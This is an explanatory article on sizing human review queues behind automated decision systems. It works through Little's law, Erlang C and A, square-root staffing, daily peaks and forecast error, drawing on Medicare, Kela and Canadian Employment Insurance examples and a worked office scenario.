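# Sizing human review queues behind automated systems for peak demand, and how model defects raise escalations and inbound contacts together

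## How work reaches human reviewers

Organisations that handle many similar cases, such as insurance claims, benefit applications or card payments, let software decide most of them and send the rest to people. The cases waiting for a person form a review queue, which some industries call an adjudication queue. A reviewer is someone with the authority to decide a case that the automated system has not settled, or has settled wrongly. Sizing the queue means working out how many reviewers must be on duty for answers to arrive in time. Most of the tools come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and from its use in call centres, which Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum review in *Telephone Call Centers*.

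In Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, software checks every claim and people review only a small number individually. According to MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter from the commission that advises Congress on the programme, private contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023. Software checks that each claim is complete, then compares it with paid and pending claims to find duplicates. For outpatient and practitioner claims, it also applies over 4.5 million coding rules, which catch services that do not belong on the same bill and quantities that make no medical sense, such as the trimming of 13 toenails. The contractor must pay a clean claim within 30 days or owe interest.

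The share of claims that reaches human reviewers depends on what one counts. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Raises Concerns Over Handling of Medicare Claims* reported that in 1993 computers resolved 90% of Medicare claims and passed 10% to people. For 2012, the trade publisher AAPC quotes a government audit office's count of about 1.4 million reviews for more than 1 billion claims, or roughly 0.14%. That count covers only reviews in which a contractor might ask the provider for medical records.

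Kela, which pays Finland's social security benefits, is much more cautious about automation. It automates a decision only when the facts are beyond dispute and the law settles the outcome, and it does not use machine learning for these decisions. For instance, its software awards child benefit and can refuse social assistance to an applicant who has sent no bank statements. About 20% of Kela's decisions were automatic in February 2026, and Kela plans to reach about 80% with a new system, according to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), a second-hand source in which a language learner reposts Finnish news. If the plan succeeds, Kela's staff will mainly handle cases that call for discretion, which probably take longer than today's average case.

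### The routes into the queue

An escalation is a case that the automated system itself sends to a human reviewer. Many systems escalate a case when the model's confidence in its answer is low. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) describes this mechanism formally. The model produces an answer and a risk score between 0 and 1, which might be one minus the probability it assigns to its preferred answer. If the score exceeds a set level, the escalation threshold, the case joins a single queue shared by all the reviewers. The threshold therefore determines how much of the inflow reviewers must handle. If 2% of cases score above it, 2% of the inflow becomes human work.

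The idea is much older than current AI. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) surveys work going back to Chow's 1970 study of the trade-off between a classifier's errors and the share of cases it declines to answer. One way to get a confidence score from a large language model is to ask it the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues use this measure in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), but warn that high agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. This matters for staffing because low-confidence errors are escalated to a reviewer, who can catch them before they cause harm, while high-confidence errors go out as decisions, and the office may learn of them only when somebody complains.

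Fixed rules send other cases to people whatever the model's score. Medicare's software rejects exact duplicates, but MedPAC notes that suspected duplicates get further checks or manual review, because two claims for the same patient, date and procedure may be legitimate. For example, a surgeon may have operated on both the left and right sides. Other rules come from legislation. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as the pension insurer Varma explains in *Adoption decision*, permits an automated decision only if the matter needs no case-specific consideration or a person has already given it that consideration. The volume of these reviews depends on how many cases meet the rule's criteria, and it can jump when someone rewrites the rule or when a faulty data feed causes the wrong cases to meet them.

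Models can also reduce the backlog that a rule creates when it sends cases to human reviewers. *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog*, by Employment Insurance Program Performance, describes a Canadian example. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicts the most likely outcome of each benefit recalculation that would otherwise need an officer, so that the office can separate out those unlikely to affect the claimant.

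Random audits add a third stream, in which people check a random sample of cases, including ones that nobody has questioned. In 2025 Medicare's audit programme sampled about 37,500 claims, or around one in 30,000 if volumes were close to those of 2023. MedPAC reports that 6.6% of payments were improper, based on that sample. Without random audits, an office learns little about the errors its system makes with high confidence. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the correct answer is revealed only if an expert reviews the case, so accepted answers yield no feedback. Audits are the easiest stream to staff because the office chooses how many to do and can usually postpone them.

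The remaining work comes from inbound contacts, which are calls, complaints or appeals started by people affected by the system, either because they dispute a decision or because they cannot get one. Kela attaches appeal instructions to its automated decisions, and the Finnish act allows a decision about a person to be automated only if that person can demand a correction free of charge, which gives them a way to reach a human.

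Few people formally appeal a decision. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, covers insurance sold through the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace. Insurers there denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%. The insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of appeals. Appeals are a poor measure of all inbound contacts, though. In an earlier KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal, and many of the others may well have telephoned. Counts of answered calls are also flawed, because they depend on how many people are available to answer as well as how many want to call. *Program administration*, the 2021–22 account by Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC) of its Employment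 Insurance scheme, reports that agents answered 1.6 million more calls than the year before and attributes the increase to better call centres and steady staffing.

### Measuring the load

The arrival rate is the number of items that join the queue in an hour. For escalations, it equals the rate of incoming cases multiplied by the share that the system declines to decide, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) puts it; inbound contacts come on top. Handle time is the working time that one item takes a reviewer, excluding its wait. The two together give the offered load:

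offered load = arrivals per hour × handle time in hours

The result is the average number of reviewers that the work would keep busy. Dividing it by the number of reviewers on duty gives utilization. At a utilization of 0.75, the average reviewer is working on an item three quarters of the time. At 1 or above, work arrives at least as fast as the team can finish it, and in the standard models the wait grows without limit. A working queue therefore needs utilization below 1, but waits can still be long because arrivals bunch together and some items take longer than others. The waiting-time formulas quantify this effect.

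Handle time is easy to underestimate. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts, and it counts any later work on errors missed in the check as part of the human work for each task. If a manager times only the first check, the recorded handle time will be too short and the team will always be behind.

Backlog means the items that have arrived but are not finished, including those under review. A service target is the promised speed of response, and it needs both a time limit and the share of items that should meet it. ESDC's *Program Administration* for 2018–19 lists two such targets for Employment Insurance. The department aimed to have an agent answer calls within 10 minutes 80% of the time, and to issue a payment or a notice of non-payment within 28 days of filing, also 80% of the time. It met the 28-day standard in 80.0% of cases. The same office can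 therefore have weeks to clear a surge in one queue and only minutes in another.

### Little's law

One formula connects backlog with delay, and it needs almost no assumptions. It says that the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item spends there:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in the system, λ (lambda) is the arrival rate and W is the average time an item spends in the system, including both waiting and handling. If 72 items arrive in an hour and each spends an average of 15 minutes in the system, then L = 72 × 0.25 = 18, so an average of 18 items are waiting or being handled at any time.

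Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, proves the law by plotting the number of items present against time. The area under the curve is the total time that all the items spend in the system. In the example, it is 72 quarter-hours, or 18 item-hours. Dividing the area by the length of the period gives L, and dividing it by the number of items gives W, so L equals the arrival rate times W. The result is exact for any finite period, even when arrivals rise and fall through the day, and it holds in whatever order reviewers take the items. If some items are already waiting when the period begins, the count must include them along with the new arrivals.

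The offered load also follows from the law if the system includes only the reviewers' desks, where an item's time in the system is its handle time. If 72 items arrive per hour and each takes 10 minutes (1/6 hour) of work, the average number of items on desks is 72 × 1/6 = 12. If each item occupies one reviewer, 12 reviewers are busy on average.

Little describes the formula as a tool for measurement, not forecasting, but writers on AI operations sometimes use it to forecast. *The Human Review Queue Is Your P0 SLA*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, considers reviewers who can resolve 60 items an hour and face 90 escalations an hour, and cites Little's law for the conclusion that the queue will grow without bound. The conclusion is right, but it follows from a utilization of 90/60, or 1.5. A manager can use Little's law to work out how long items spent in the queue, given how many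 there were, but not to predict how many there will be.

### The running example

The later calculations all use one invented office, with round figures so that readers can check them by hand.

| Quantity | Normal state | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,400 an hour | assumed; 24,000 over a 10-hour day |
| Escalations | 48 an hour | 2% of cases |
| Inbound contacts | 24 an hour | 1% of cases |
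| Arrival rate at the review queue | 72 an hour | 48 + 24 |
| Handle time | 10 minutes | assumed, the same for both streams |
| Offered load | 12 reviewers | 72 × 1/6 hour |
| Reviewers on duty | 16 | assumed |
| Utilization | 75% | 12 ÷ 16 |

Each reviewer can finish six items an hour, so the 16 together can finish 96 an hour, while 72 arrive. Unless stated otherwise, the average arrival rate is the same in every hour of the day, though individual items arrive at irregular times. The 16 are the people working on the queue, and the office would have to employ more to cover breaks, leave and training. Where the office needs a service target, it promises to start 80% of items within ten minutes. It runs no random audits, which would add to the arrival rate in a real office.

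We assume that one pool of reviewers handles both escalations and inbound contacts, a simplification with some basis in practice. Medicare's contractors process claims, answer providers' inquiries and hear first-level appeals. Bartolucci and Vivo also assume in their model that escaped errors return to the same team as complaints, escalations or audits. An organisation that assigns telephone calls and difficult files to different staff would need a separate calculation for each group.

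A defect is a fault in the model, its data or its rules that affects many cases in the same way. An incident is a period when a defect or an outside shock changes the flow of work to reviewers. In the example, an incident triples both the escalation rate and the inbound contact rate for four hours. Incidents take up 2% of working hours, so there is one every 200 working hours, or about one every 20 working days.

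Published rates differ too widely for any of these to be typical. The tianpan.co post works through an example in which 3% of requests are escalated and each takes four minutes of work. It also calls an escalation rate of 10 to 15% healthy, without giving a source. Medicare's 2012 reviews covered a small fraction of 1% of claims. The calculation is the same at any of these rates.

### Two claims to test

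Some people who build and run human review offices say that capacity should be set for peak demand, because an office staffed for its average hour will fail in its busiest ones. Another claim among them is that a model defect raises escalations and inbound contacts together, so reviewers face both surges at once.

Practitioners tend to present claims about escalation peaks as fact. tianpan.co's *When No One Answers the Escalation* argues that escalations come in bursts, that a model regression (a new version that performs worse than the old) can set off many at once, and that staffing for the average guarantees an overflow in every burst. The post offers no data and does not discuss inbound contacts. Its companion piece on the review queue puts peaks at three to five times the daily average, also without a source, and adds that customers who wait too long escalate again. That would link escalations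 and inbound contacts through delay rather than through a defect that raises both directly.

The research models do not settle the matter either, because they assume parts of it. Wang and Rachev assume that the model's reliability drifts between better and worse states, and that the same risk score carries a higher expected cost of error in a worse state. Bartolucci and Vivo likewise assume that escaped errors return to the team. The claim about peaks can largely be tested with arithmetic, given a service target and a pattern of demand. Testing the claim about defects requires records from offices where something went wrong, with escalations and inbound contacts counted separately over the same hours or days.

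## Why staffing to the average produces long waits

The example office has an offered load of 12, so a manager who staffs to the average would put 12 reviewers on duty. Even if the manager knew that the arrival rate was always 72 items an hour, with no incidents or busy season, the 12 reviewers would still fall behind because items arrive at uneven intervals.

The usual model of irregular arrivals is the Poisson process, in which each item arrives independently of the others. It suits work that comes from many people acting separately. The office receives an average of 12 items in ten minutes, with a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5. Roughly one ten-minute period in ten brings 17 or more. Quiet periods do not make up for busy ones, because when only seven items arrive, some reviewers sit idle and the office cannot save their unused time for later.

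Over a ten-hour day, 720 items arrive on average, and 12 reviewers can finish 720 on average if they are never idle. Both totals vary, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 38 items. The team has no spare capacity to clear a queue once it forms. If the day began with an empty queue, it would end with 25 to 30 items waiting on average, and the backlog would keep growing if the office carried it over. The queue never reaches a steady state, so it has no long-run average wait.

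### The Erlang C formula

With more than 12 reviewers, the queue settles, and the Erlang C formula gives the chance that a new item will wait. Agner Krarup Erlang developed this kind of model in the early twentieth century for telephone traffic in Copenhagen. The formula assumes Poisson arrivals at a constant average rate and a single line served in order of arrival. It also assumes that any reviewer can take any item and that items stay in line until a reviewer takes them. Handle times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, in which most items take less than the average time and a few take several times the average.

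Write a for the offered load, s for the number of reviewers, h for the mean handle time and ρ (rho) for utilization, which is a/s. The derivation tracks the number of items in the office, both waiting and on desks. Over a long period, that number rises from k to k + 1 as often as it falls from k + 1 to k. Arrivals push it up at a constant rate, while completions pull it down at a rate that depends on how many reviewers are busy. Balancing the two gives the share of time that the office spends with each number of items:

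- While some reviewers are free, the share for k + 1 items is the share for k items times a/(k + 1).
- Once all s are busy, each further item multiplies the share by ρ.
- The shares must add up to 1, which determines all of them.

Adding the shares for s or more items gives the fraction of time when every reviewer is busy. Poisson arrivals show no preference for busy or quiet moments, so this is also the chance C that a new item waits. In the form that van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, use, it is:

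C = (aˢ/s!) ÷ [(1 − ρ)(1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!) + aˢ/s!]

The mean wait before a reviewer starts an item, counting those that do not wait at all, is then:

mean wait = C × h/(s − a)

The factorials are awkward to calculate by hand, but Erlang's other formula, Erlang B, avoids them. It gives the share of callers turned away from a system with no waiting room. B starts at 1 for zero reviewers. For each added reviewer n, the new B is aB/(n + aB), using the old B on the right. After the last reviewer is added, C = 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/B). For a load of 12 and 16 reviewers, B is 0.060 and C is 0.205, so the mean wait is 0.205 × 10/4, or about half a minute.

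| Reviewers | Utilization | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Started within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | no steady state | no steady state | no steady state |
| 13 | 92% | 70% | 7.0 minutes | 74% |
| 14 | 86% | 48% | 2.4 minutes | 93% |
| 15 | 80% | 32% | 1.1 minutes | 98% |
| 16 | 75% | 20% | 0.5 minutes | over 99% |

The last column is calculated from the chance of waiting longer than a time t, which is C × e^(−(s − a)t/h). Thirteen reviewers are too few to meet the office's target of starting 80% of items within ten minutes, but 14 meet it comfortably. On a perfectly steady day, the office's 16 reviewers are therefore two more than the target requires.

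The first spare reviewer makes the queue stable, and the second cuts the mean wait by about two thirds. After that the gains shrink quickly. A small team at high utilization is also very sensitive to errors in the forecast arrival rate. If 5% more items arrive than the manager expected, the load rises to 12.6, and the mean wait with 13 reviewers goes from 7 minutes to about 22. With 16 reviewers, the same error raises it from about 31 seconds to 49. The wait grows more with 13 reviewers because the extra 0.6 of load uses up more than half of their spare capacity, s − a, but only 15% of the spare capacity of 16 reviewers.

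All these figures are long-run averages. With 13 reviewers, the queue takes many hours to settle, so an office that started each day with an empty queue would have a mean wait below seven minutes over a ten-hour day. With 16, the queue settles within an hour or two, and the formula describes most of the day well.

### Square-root staffing

Managers who want a quick answer can use a rule of thumb, which also shows how the need for spare staff changes with size. Imagine a team so large that every item gets a reviewer at once. The number of busy reviewers would then follow a Poisson distribution with mean a and standard deviation √a. A real team can cope most of the time if it is larger than the mean by some multiple of that standard deviation:

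s = a + β√a

The multiple β (beta) sets the quality of service. The office's 16 reviewers correspond to a β of about 1.15, since 1.15 × √12 is 4. If the number of busy reviewers followed a normal curve, all 16 would be busy about 12% of the time, but the exact figure is 20%. The 12% estimate is too low because the imaginary team always has another person to start on the next item. When a real team is fully occupied, a queue builds up and takes time to clear.

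Halfin and Whitt (1981), in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, worked out the correct limit. Earlier theorems had covered two extremes. If the team stays the same size while utilization approaches 100%, almost every item waits. If the team and its work grow together at a fixed utilization, almost none does. Neither resembles a typical office, so Halfin and Whitt let the team grow and utilization approach 100% while holding the chance that everyone is busy constant. That chance tends to:

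g(β) = 1 ÷ [1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at β and Φ is the area under it to the left of β. Square-root staffing is the only pattern of growth that keeps the limit strictly between 0 and 1. Erlang had explored such queues numerically, according to *Steady-state analysis of a multi-server queue in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2007), before Halfin and Whitt supplied the formal analysis.

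For the office, g(β) gives a 17% chance of waiting, which is close to the exact 20% for so small a team. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compared the rule with exact calculations across a range of loads and limits on the chance of waiting, and it was never off by more than one reviewer. For the office, it is one reviewer short. The rule gives 16 reviewers for a limit of 20%, but the chance of waiting with 16 is 20.5%, so the office needs 17.

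The spare capacity grows only with the square root of the load, so large teams need proportionally less of it. In the next table, β stays at 1.15 and the handle time stays at ten minutes.

| Offered load | Reviewers | Spare, as a share of load | Utilization | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 67% | 60% | 24% | 71 seconds |
| 12 | 16 | 33% | 75% | 20% | 31 seconds |
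| 48 | 56 | 17% | 86% | 19% | 14 seconds |
| 1,200 | 1,240 | 3% | 97% | 17% | 3 seconds |

A utilization of 97% would be unworkable for the small office but is comfortable for the very large one, so a fixed utilization target is a bad guide to staffing. An office that grew from a load of 12 to 1,200 and still staffed a third above its load would have 400 people idle on average. If it kept only its original four spare reviewers, about 86% of items would wait.

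By the same arithmetic, a shared queue gives shorter waits than separate ones. If each of the office's 16 reviewers had a separate queue with an equal share of the work, utilization would still be 75%, but the mean wait would rise from half a minute to 30 minutes, because items would wait behind one busy reviewer while others sat idle. Splitting the reviewers into two groups, with ten on escalations and six on inbound contacts, would also lengthen the mean waits, to about 2.0 and 1.4 minutes respectively. An organisation may still have good reasons to separate the streams, such as different skills or legal authority, but it needs more people to give the same service.

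When n independent sources send in work, a surge from one often coincides with a lull from another, so the mean workload grows in proportion to n but the standard deviation only in proportion to √n. Large teams therefore need less spare capacity relative to their workload. This advantage disappears when a shared cause, such as a defect, raises work from all the sources together.

### People who give up waiting

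Erlang C assumes that every item stays in the queue until a reviewer takes it. Telephone callers often hang up, so the Erlang A model (A for abandonment) gives each caller a patience limit, which also follows an exponential distribution. Whitt's *Efficiency-Driven Heavy-Traffic Approximations for Many-Server Queues with Abandonments* studies a model of this type for call centres that bring in no revenue and often provide service of low to moderate quality.

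When callers can give up, the queue reaches a steady state even if the team has no spare capacity, because a longer queue loses more people. Suppose 12 reviewers face a load of 12, and callers are willing to wait ten minutes on average. The mean handle time is also ten minutes, so each person leaves at the same rate whether waiting or being served, and the number present follows a Poisson distribution with mean 12. On average 1.4 people are waiting, and about eight of the 72 who call each hour give up, which keeps the mean wait to a little over a minute.

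This office fails to serve 11% of its callers, though a manager who looked only at the waiting time might think it had enough staff. Some of those callers will be back. Bartolucci and Vivo note that customers who face a long wait may call again later or open a second channel, as well as abandon the service. Erlang A treats lost callers as work that has gone away, so it understates the load if many of them return.

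An escalated case usually stays in the queue until somebody decides it, and the person it concerns may not know that it is waiting. A claimant could withdraw an application, but few who need the money will do so over a delay. Two thirds of the example office's arrivals are escalations, so Erlang C is the safer model for it. Using Erlang A for the whole queue would assume that abandonment reduces the load, which is not true of most of the office's work.

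### A few long cases

Handle times matter through their spread as well as their average. For one reviewer with Poisson arrivals and any pattern of handle times, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × h

Here c² is the squared coefficient of variation of the handle time, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 if handle times are exponentially distributed.

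The formula follows from Little's law. A new item waits for the items ahead of it in the queue and for the reviewer to finish the current case. By Little's law, the average number of items ahead is the arrival rate times the mean wait, and clearing them takes ρ times the mean wait. The reviewer is busy with probability ρ, and when they are, the current case has an average of h(1 + c²)/2 left. This is more than half the mean handle time when handle times vary, because long cases take up more of the day, so a new item is more likely to arrive during one. Adding the two parts and solving for the mean wait gives the formula.

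Suppose one reviewer is busy 75% of the time on cases that average ten minutes. The mean wait is 15 minutes if every case takes exactly ten minutes, and 30 minutes if handle times are exponential. If 95% of cases take five minutes and the other 5% take 105 minutes, the average is still ten minutes, but the squared coefficient of variation (c²) is 4.75 and the mean wait rises to 86 minutes.

Long cases delay a team less than a lone reviewer, since each one ties up only one person. A common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by the same factor, (1 + c²)/2. With this mix of cases, the mean wait would rise from half a minute to about a minute and a half for 16 reviewers, and from 7 minutes to about 20 for 13 reviewers. Handling times in real review queues probably have long tails too. If the software settles the simple cases, those left for people include disputed and badly documented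 ones, which vary a good deal in how much work they need.

### When AI assistance lengthens the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to show that an AI tool can save human time on the average task and still make tasks wait longer. In their manual workflow, a task takes an hour on average with little variation (c² = 0.10). In their AI-assisted workflow, the AI produces a draft and a person checks it for half an hour. In 15% of cases the person misses an error, which causes a little over two hours of further work on average. Mean human time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25 because most tasks take exactly half an hour and a few take several hours.

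Whether manual work or AI gives the shorter wait depends on how busy the team is. The paper treats the team as one server that can do an hour of work per hour. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the mean wait is about five hours for manual work and three with AI. The two waits are equal at roughly 0.76 tasks an hour. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to its limit that AI's 15% saving in work outweighs the extra variation it adds. Below that rate, AI reduces the work per task but lengthens the wait, which the paper calls the "variance wedge".

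The two effects can also combine. If 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, the manual team is overloaded. Under the paper's stability condition, sending at least 61% of tasks through the AI route would bring the load below capacity, but customers would still wait longer than with an equally loaded team whose tasks varied less.

This is a mathematical model with chosen numbers, and the paper includes no field data on queues. Two of the model's simplifications probably exaggerate the wedge. It treats the team as a single server, so one long task blocks everybody, whereas in a team of 16 the other 15 would carry on. It also adds later repair work to the original task, as if the reviewer did both in one sitting. If repairs came back later as separate items, the same figures would give a mean wait of about 33 minutes at 0.5 tasks an hour, no longer than for manual work, although a failed task would have to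 wait twice. Even without these simplifications, an office that records only its mean handle time cannot tell whether a new tool will shorten its queue.

### Escalations from AI agents

The formulas also apply where the inflow comes from AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of actions. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes a design in which an agent must suspend certain actions until a person rules on them. In the paper's main example, a purchasing agent must pause any order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody decides within ten minutes. Besanson argues that approving it by default would make human oversight meaningless just when reviewers are overloaded.

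The design uses Erlang C to calculate the mean wait for a reviewer and compares it with the "reversibility window", the time during which the action can still be undone without mounting cost. If the mean wait is longer than the window, the organisation must add reviewers, change the rule that triggers escalation, or block such actions. Choosing a sensible escalation rule therefore requires knowing how many reviewers will be available.

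Besanson ran the design on a simulated purchasing task. Each run had 1,000 orders and produced about 160 escalations, which came from large orders and first-time suppliers. Two reviewers handled the escalations, taking six minutes per case on average. Their utilization was about 0.42, which Besanson describes as well below saturation. At that utilization, Erlang C gives a mean wait of about 1.3 minutes, far inside a ten-minute window.

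The mean makes this arrangement look safer than it is. The system automatically refuses an order unless the reviewer finishes within the ten minutes, so handle time counts too. If handle times are exponential, as the paper assumes, 19% of cases take more than ten minutes of work even if a reviewer starts at once. Adding the time in the queue raises the share that miss the deadline to about 26%, or somewhat less if reviewers drop a case when its time runs out. So if all the escalations had the ten-minute limit, the system would refuse between a fifth and a quarter of them, even though reviewers would be idle more than half the time. A third reviewer would barely help, because most of the delay is in the work itself. The organisation would need a longer window or quicker decisions, and it should set its target as a share of cases decided in time.

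## Daily peaks, forecast error and the deadline for an answer

The calculations so far assumed that an average of 72 items arrived in every hour of the day. Demand actually follows patterns by hour, weekday and season, and a manager with records from earlier weeks can plan for most of them by moving reviewers to the busy hours. Forecasts will still have errors, because the underlying rate on a particular morning may be well above or below the rate on similar mornings in the past. Handling those errors requires spare capacity or people who can step in at short notice. Defects can also multiply demand, but they follow no daily pattern.

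### Staffing hour by hour

Suppose the example office still receives 720 items over its ten-hour day, but the busiest hour brings 1.5 times the hourly average, or 108 items. The offered load in that hour is 18, compared with an average of 12 over the day.

| Hour of the day | Arrivals | Offered load | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 7.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 58 | 9.6 | 11 |
| 3 | 79 | 13.2 | 15 |
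| 4 | 101 | 16.8 | 19 |
| 5 | 108 | 18.0 | 20 |
| 6 | 94 | 15.6 | 17 |
| 7 | 79 | 13.2 | 15 |
| 8 | 65 | 10.8 | 12 |
| 9 | 50 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 43 | 7.2 | 9 |

The last column gives the smallest team that, according to Erlang C, would start 80% of items within ten minutes if each hour's arrival rate continued indefinitely. Much call-centre software similarly divides the day into short intervals, often of 15 or 30 minutes, and applies a steady-rate formula to each. Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006), in *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System*, conclude that this method works well if items take about five to ten minutes, the service standard is high and the rate changes little within an interval. The method is inaccurate when the team is too small, because it treats each interval as independent and so ignores any backlog carried over from the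 previous one.

The office's usual 16 reviewers would fall behind in the fourth and fifth hours. Even if items arrived at regular intervals, about 16 items would be waiting at the end of the fifth hour, and a new one would wait about ten minutes. Irregular arrivals would make the queue longer. The manager might not see this in the daily figures, because the busiest hour brings only 15% of the day's items. The office could start all of those items late and still meet its 80% target for the day.

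Varying the number of reviewers by hour can cover the peak with fewer hours of work than keeping 16 people on duty all day. The hourly numbers in the table add up to 137 reviewer-hours, while a constant team of 16 uses 160 and has too many people in the morning and evening. Few offices could follow the table exactly, since people work shifts of several hours. If the same team has to stay all day, the traditional approach is to size it for the busiest hour, which here means 20 reviewers and 200 reviewer-hours. Green and colleagues call it tempting but dangerous to staff for average performance over a long shift, because that leaves too few people at the peak. They also note that managers can add people during the day by keeping some on site for training or other work that can wait.

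### The peak reaches reviewers late

The number of busy reviewers peaks after arrivals do, because each item occupies a reviewer for some time after it comes in. Green and colleagues explain this with the imaginary team behind square-root staffing, in which no item ever waits. The reviewers who are busy at a given moment are working on items that arrived earlier, so their number depends on the arrival rate in the recent past. If the rate changes smoothly, the relation is approximately:

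mean number busy at time t = arrival rate at time (t − lag) × h

lag = h × (1 + c²)/2

Here h and c² have the same meaning as in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. With exponential handle times, the lag equals the mean handle time, which is ten minutes in the example. With the earlier mix of five-minute and 105-minute cases, the lag is nearly half an hour.

Long cases also flatten the peak. In an example from Green and colleagues with five-hour cases, multiplying the highest arrival rate by the handle time gives 150 busy staff. Under their exact formula, the peak is about 142 and comes more than four hours after arrivals are highest. A team that investigates long cases and receives most of them in the morning should therefore have its largest shift in the afternoon. *Server Staffing to Meet Time-Varying Demand* uses the same imaginary team to set staff numbers through the day so that the chance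 of waiting stays at or just below a target.

The lag is much longer if the real team is too small. Its backlog keeps growing until items arrive more slowly than the team can finish them, which may be hours after the busiest time.

### When the forecast is wrong

*Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) examined a year of records from an Israeli bank's small call centre, including about 450,000 calls from people who asked to speak to an agent. Within six-minute blocks, the bank's regular calls arrived almost exactly as a Poisson process would predict, but its rate was much harder to predict from one day to the next.

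A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. In a longer version of the study, Brown and colleagues tested whether this held for the daily number of calls about share trading in November and December 1999. Calls averaged 189 on the nine Mondays, with a variance of 1,052, and 163 on the eight Sundays, with a variance of 475. The test rejected the Poisson assumption for every weekday except Thursday. Subtracting the Poisson variance from the Monday variance gives an estimated standard deviation in the underlying call rate of about 16% of its mean.

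Brown and colleagues then forecast arrivals from the time of day and the previous day's volume. The typical error for a quarter-hour was 16% of the arrival rate around midday and 25% early in the morning and late in the evening. Knowing the previous day's volume cut the error in predicting daily volume by about half. But Koçağa, Armony and Ward (2014), in *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing*, report that call centres typically decide each day's staffing at least a week ahead. Managers don't yet know the previous day's volume at that point, so the error they have to plan for is probably larger.

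In the example office, arrivals 16% above the forecast would raise the busiest hour's load from 18 to 20.9, which is more than 20 reviewers can handle. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 16%, the load would exceed 20 on about one day in four. Meeting the ten-minute target at a load of 20.9 takes 23 reviewers. A load of 18 requires two extra reviewers because arrivals are irregularly spaced, and a typical forecast error adds three more.

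Forecast error matters even more for large teams, because it grows in proportion to the load, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the load. Green and colleagues consider a call centre with a load of 400. A generous square-root rule (β = 2) adds 40 agents, but if the forecast is 10% too low, the extra work takes up all of them. The team of 1,240 in the earlier table, which had a load of 1,200 and a mean wait of three seconds, would be overloaded if the forecast were only 4% too low.

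Maman, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Demand for Service*, measured how fast the variation in arrivals grows with their mean number. They assumed the standard deviation is proportional to the mean raised to a power c, which is 0.5 for a Poisson process. For 263 ordinary weekdays at an Israeli bank, they found a c of about 0.80 to 0.88 for counts per half-hour and 0.72 to 0.79 for counts per five minutes. At 1,000 calls per half-hour, their fitted lines give a standard deviation of roughly 180 to 230, against 32 for a Poisson process. They propose increasing spare capacity in proportion to the load raised to the power c, instead of its square root.

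These figures probably overstate the error of a good forecast, because the counts cover a whole year and some of the spread must come from seasonal changes that a manager could anticipate. The result also depends on the kind of demand. Hourly arrivals at a hospital emergency department, which Maman and colleagues also studied, had a c close to 0.5. An office needs to estimate its own c, which it can do from a year of counts, before it relies on the economies of scale expected from square-root staffing.

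Arrival counts can also understate the peak. At the bank that Brown and colleagues studied, calls took longest in the busiest hours, apparently because the mix of callers was different then. The offered load therefore rose more sharply than the number of calls.

One remedy for forecast error is to pay an outside firm for each item it takes. Koçağa and colleagues propose fixing the size of the in-house team in advance and sending new calls to the outside firm whenever the number of callers in the system passes a threshold. This arrangement suits simple telephone questions better than review decisions, since an outside reviewer would need the authority to make those decisions.

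### Which peak matters

The case for sizing to the busiest hour depends on the ten-minute target. Green and colleagues assume that requests must be served soon after they arrive and that an organisation can store up little work. Many reviews do not fit these assumptions. If an office promises an answer by the next working day, its reviewers can use the quiet hours to finish what came in during the busy ones.

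How far this helps depends on the time allowed. Suppose a constant team takes items in order of arrival and arrivals are perfectly regular within each hour. Every item will start in time if the work that arrives in any stretch of the day is no more than the team can do in that stretch plus the time allowed. The number of reviewers must therefore be at least:

reviewers = work arriving in the stretch ÷ (length of the stretch + time allowed)

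The stretch that gives the highest answer decides the size of the team. For the example day, the results are:

| Time allowed before an item starts | Stretch that decides | Work arriving in it | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Busiest hour | 18 reviewer-hours | 18 |
| 10 minutes | Busiest 2 hours | 34.8 reviewer-hours | 16.1 |
| 30 minutes | Busiest 3 hours | 50.4 reviewer-hours | 14.4 |
| 1 hour | Busiest 5 hours | 76.8 reviewer-hours | 12.8 |
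| 84 minutes or more | The whole day, repeated | 120 reviewer-hours a day | 12 |

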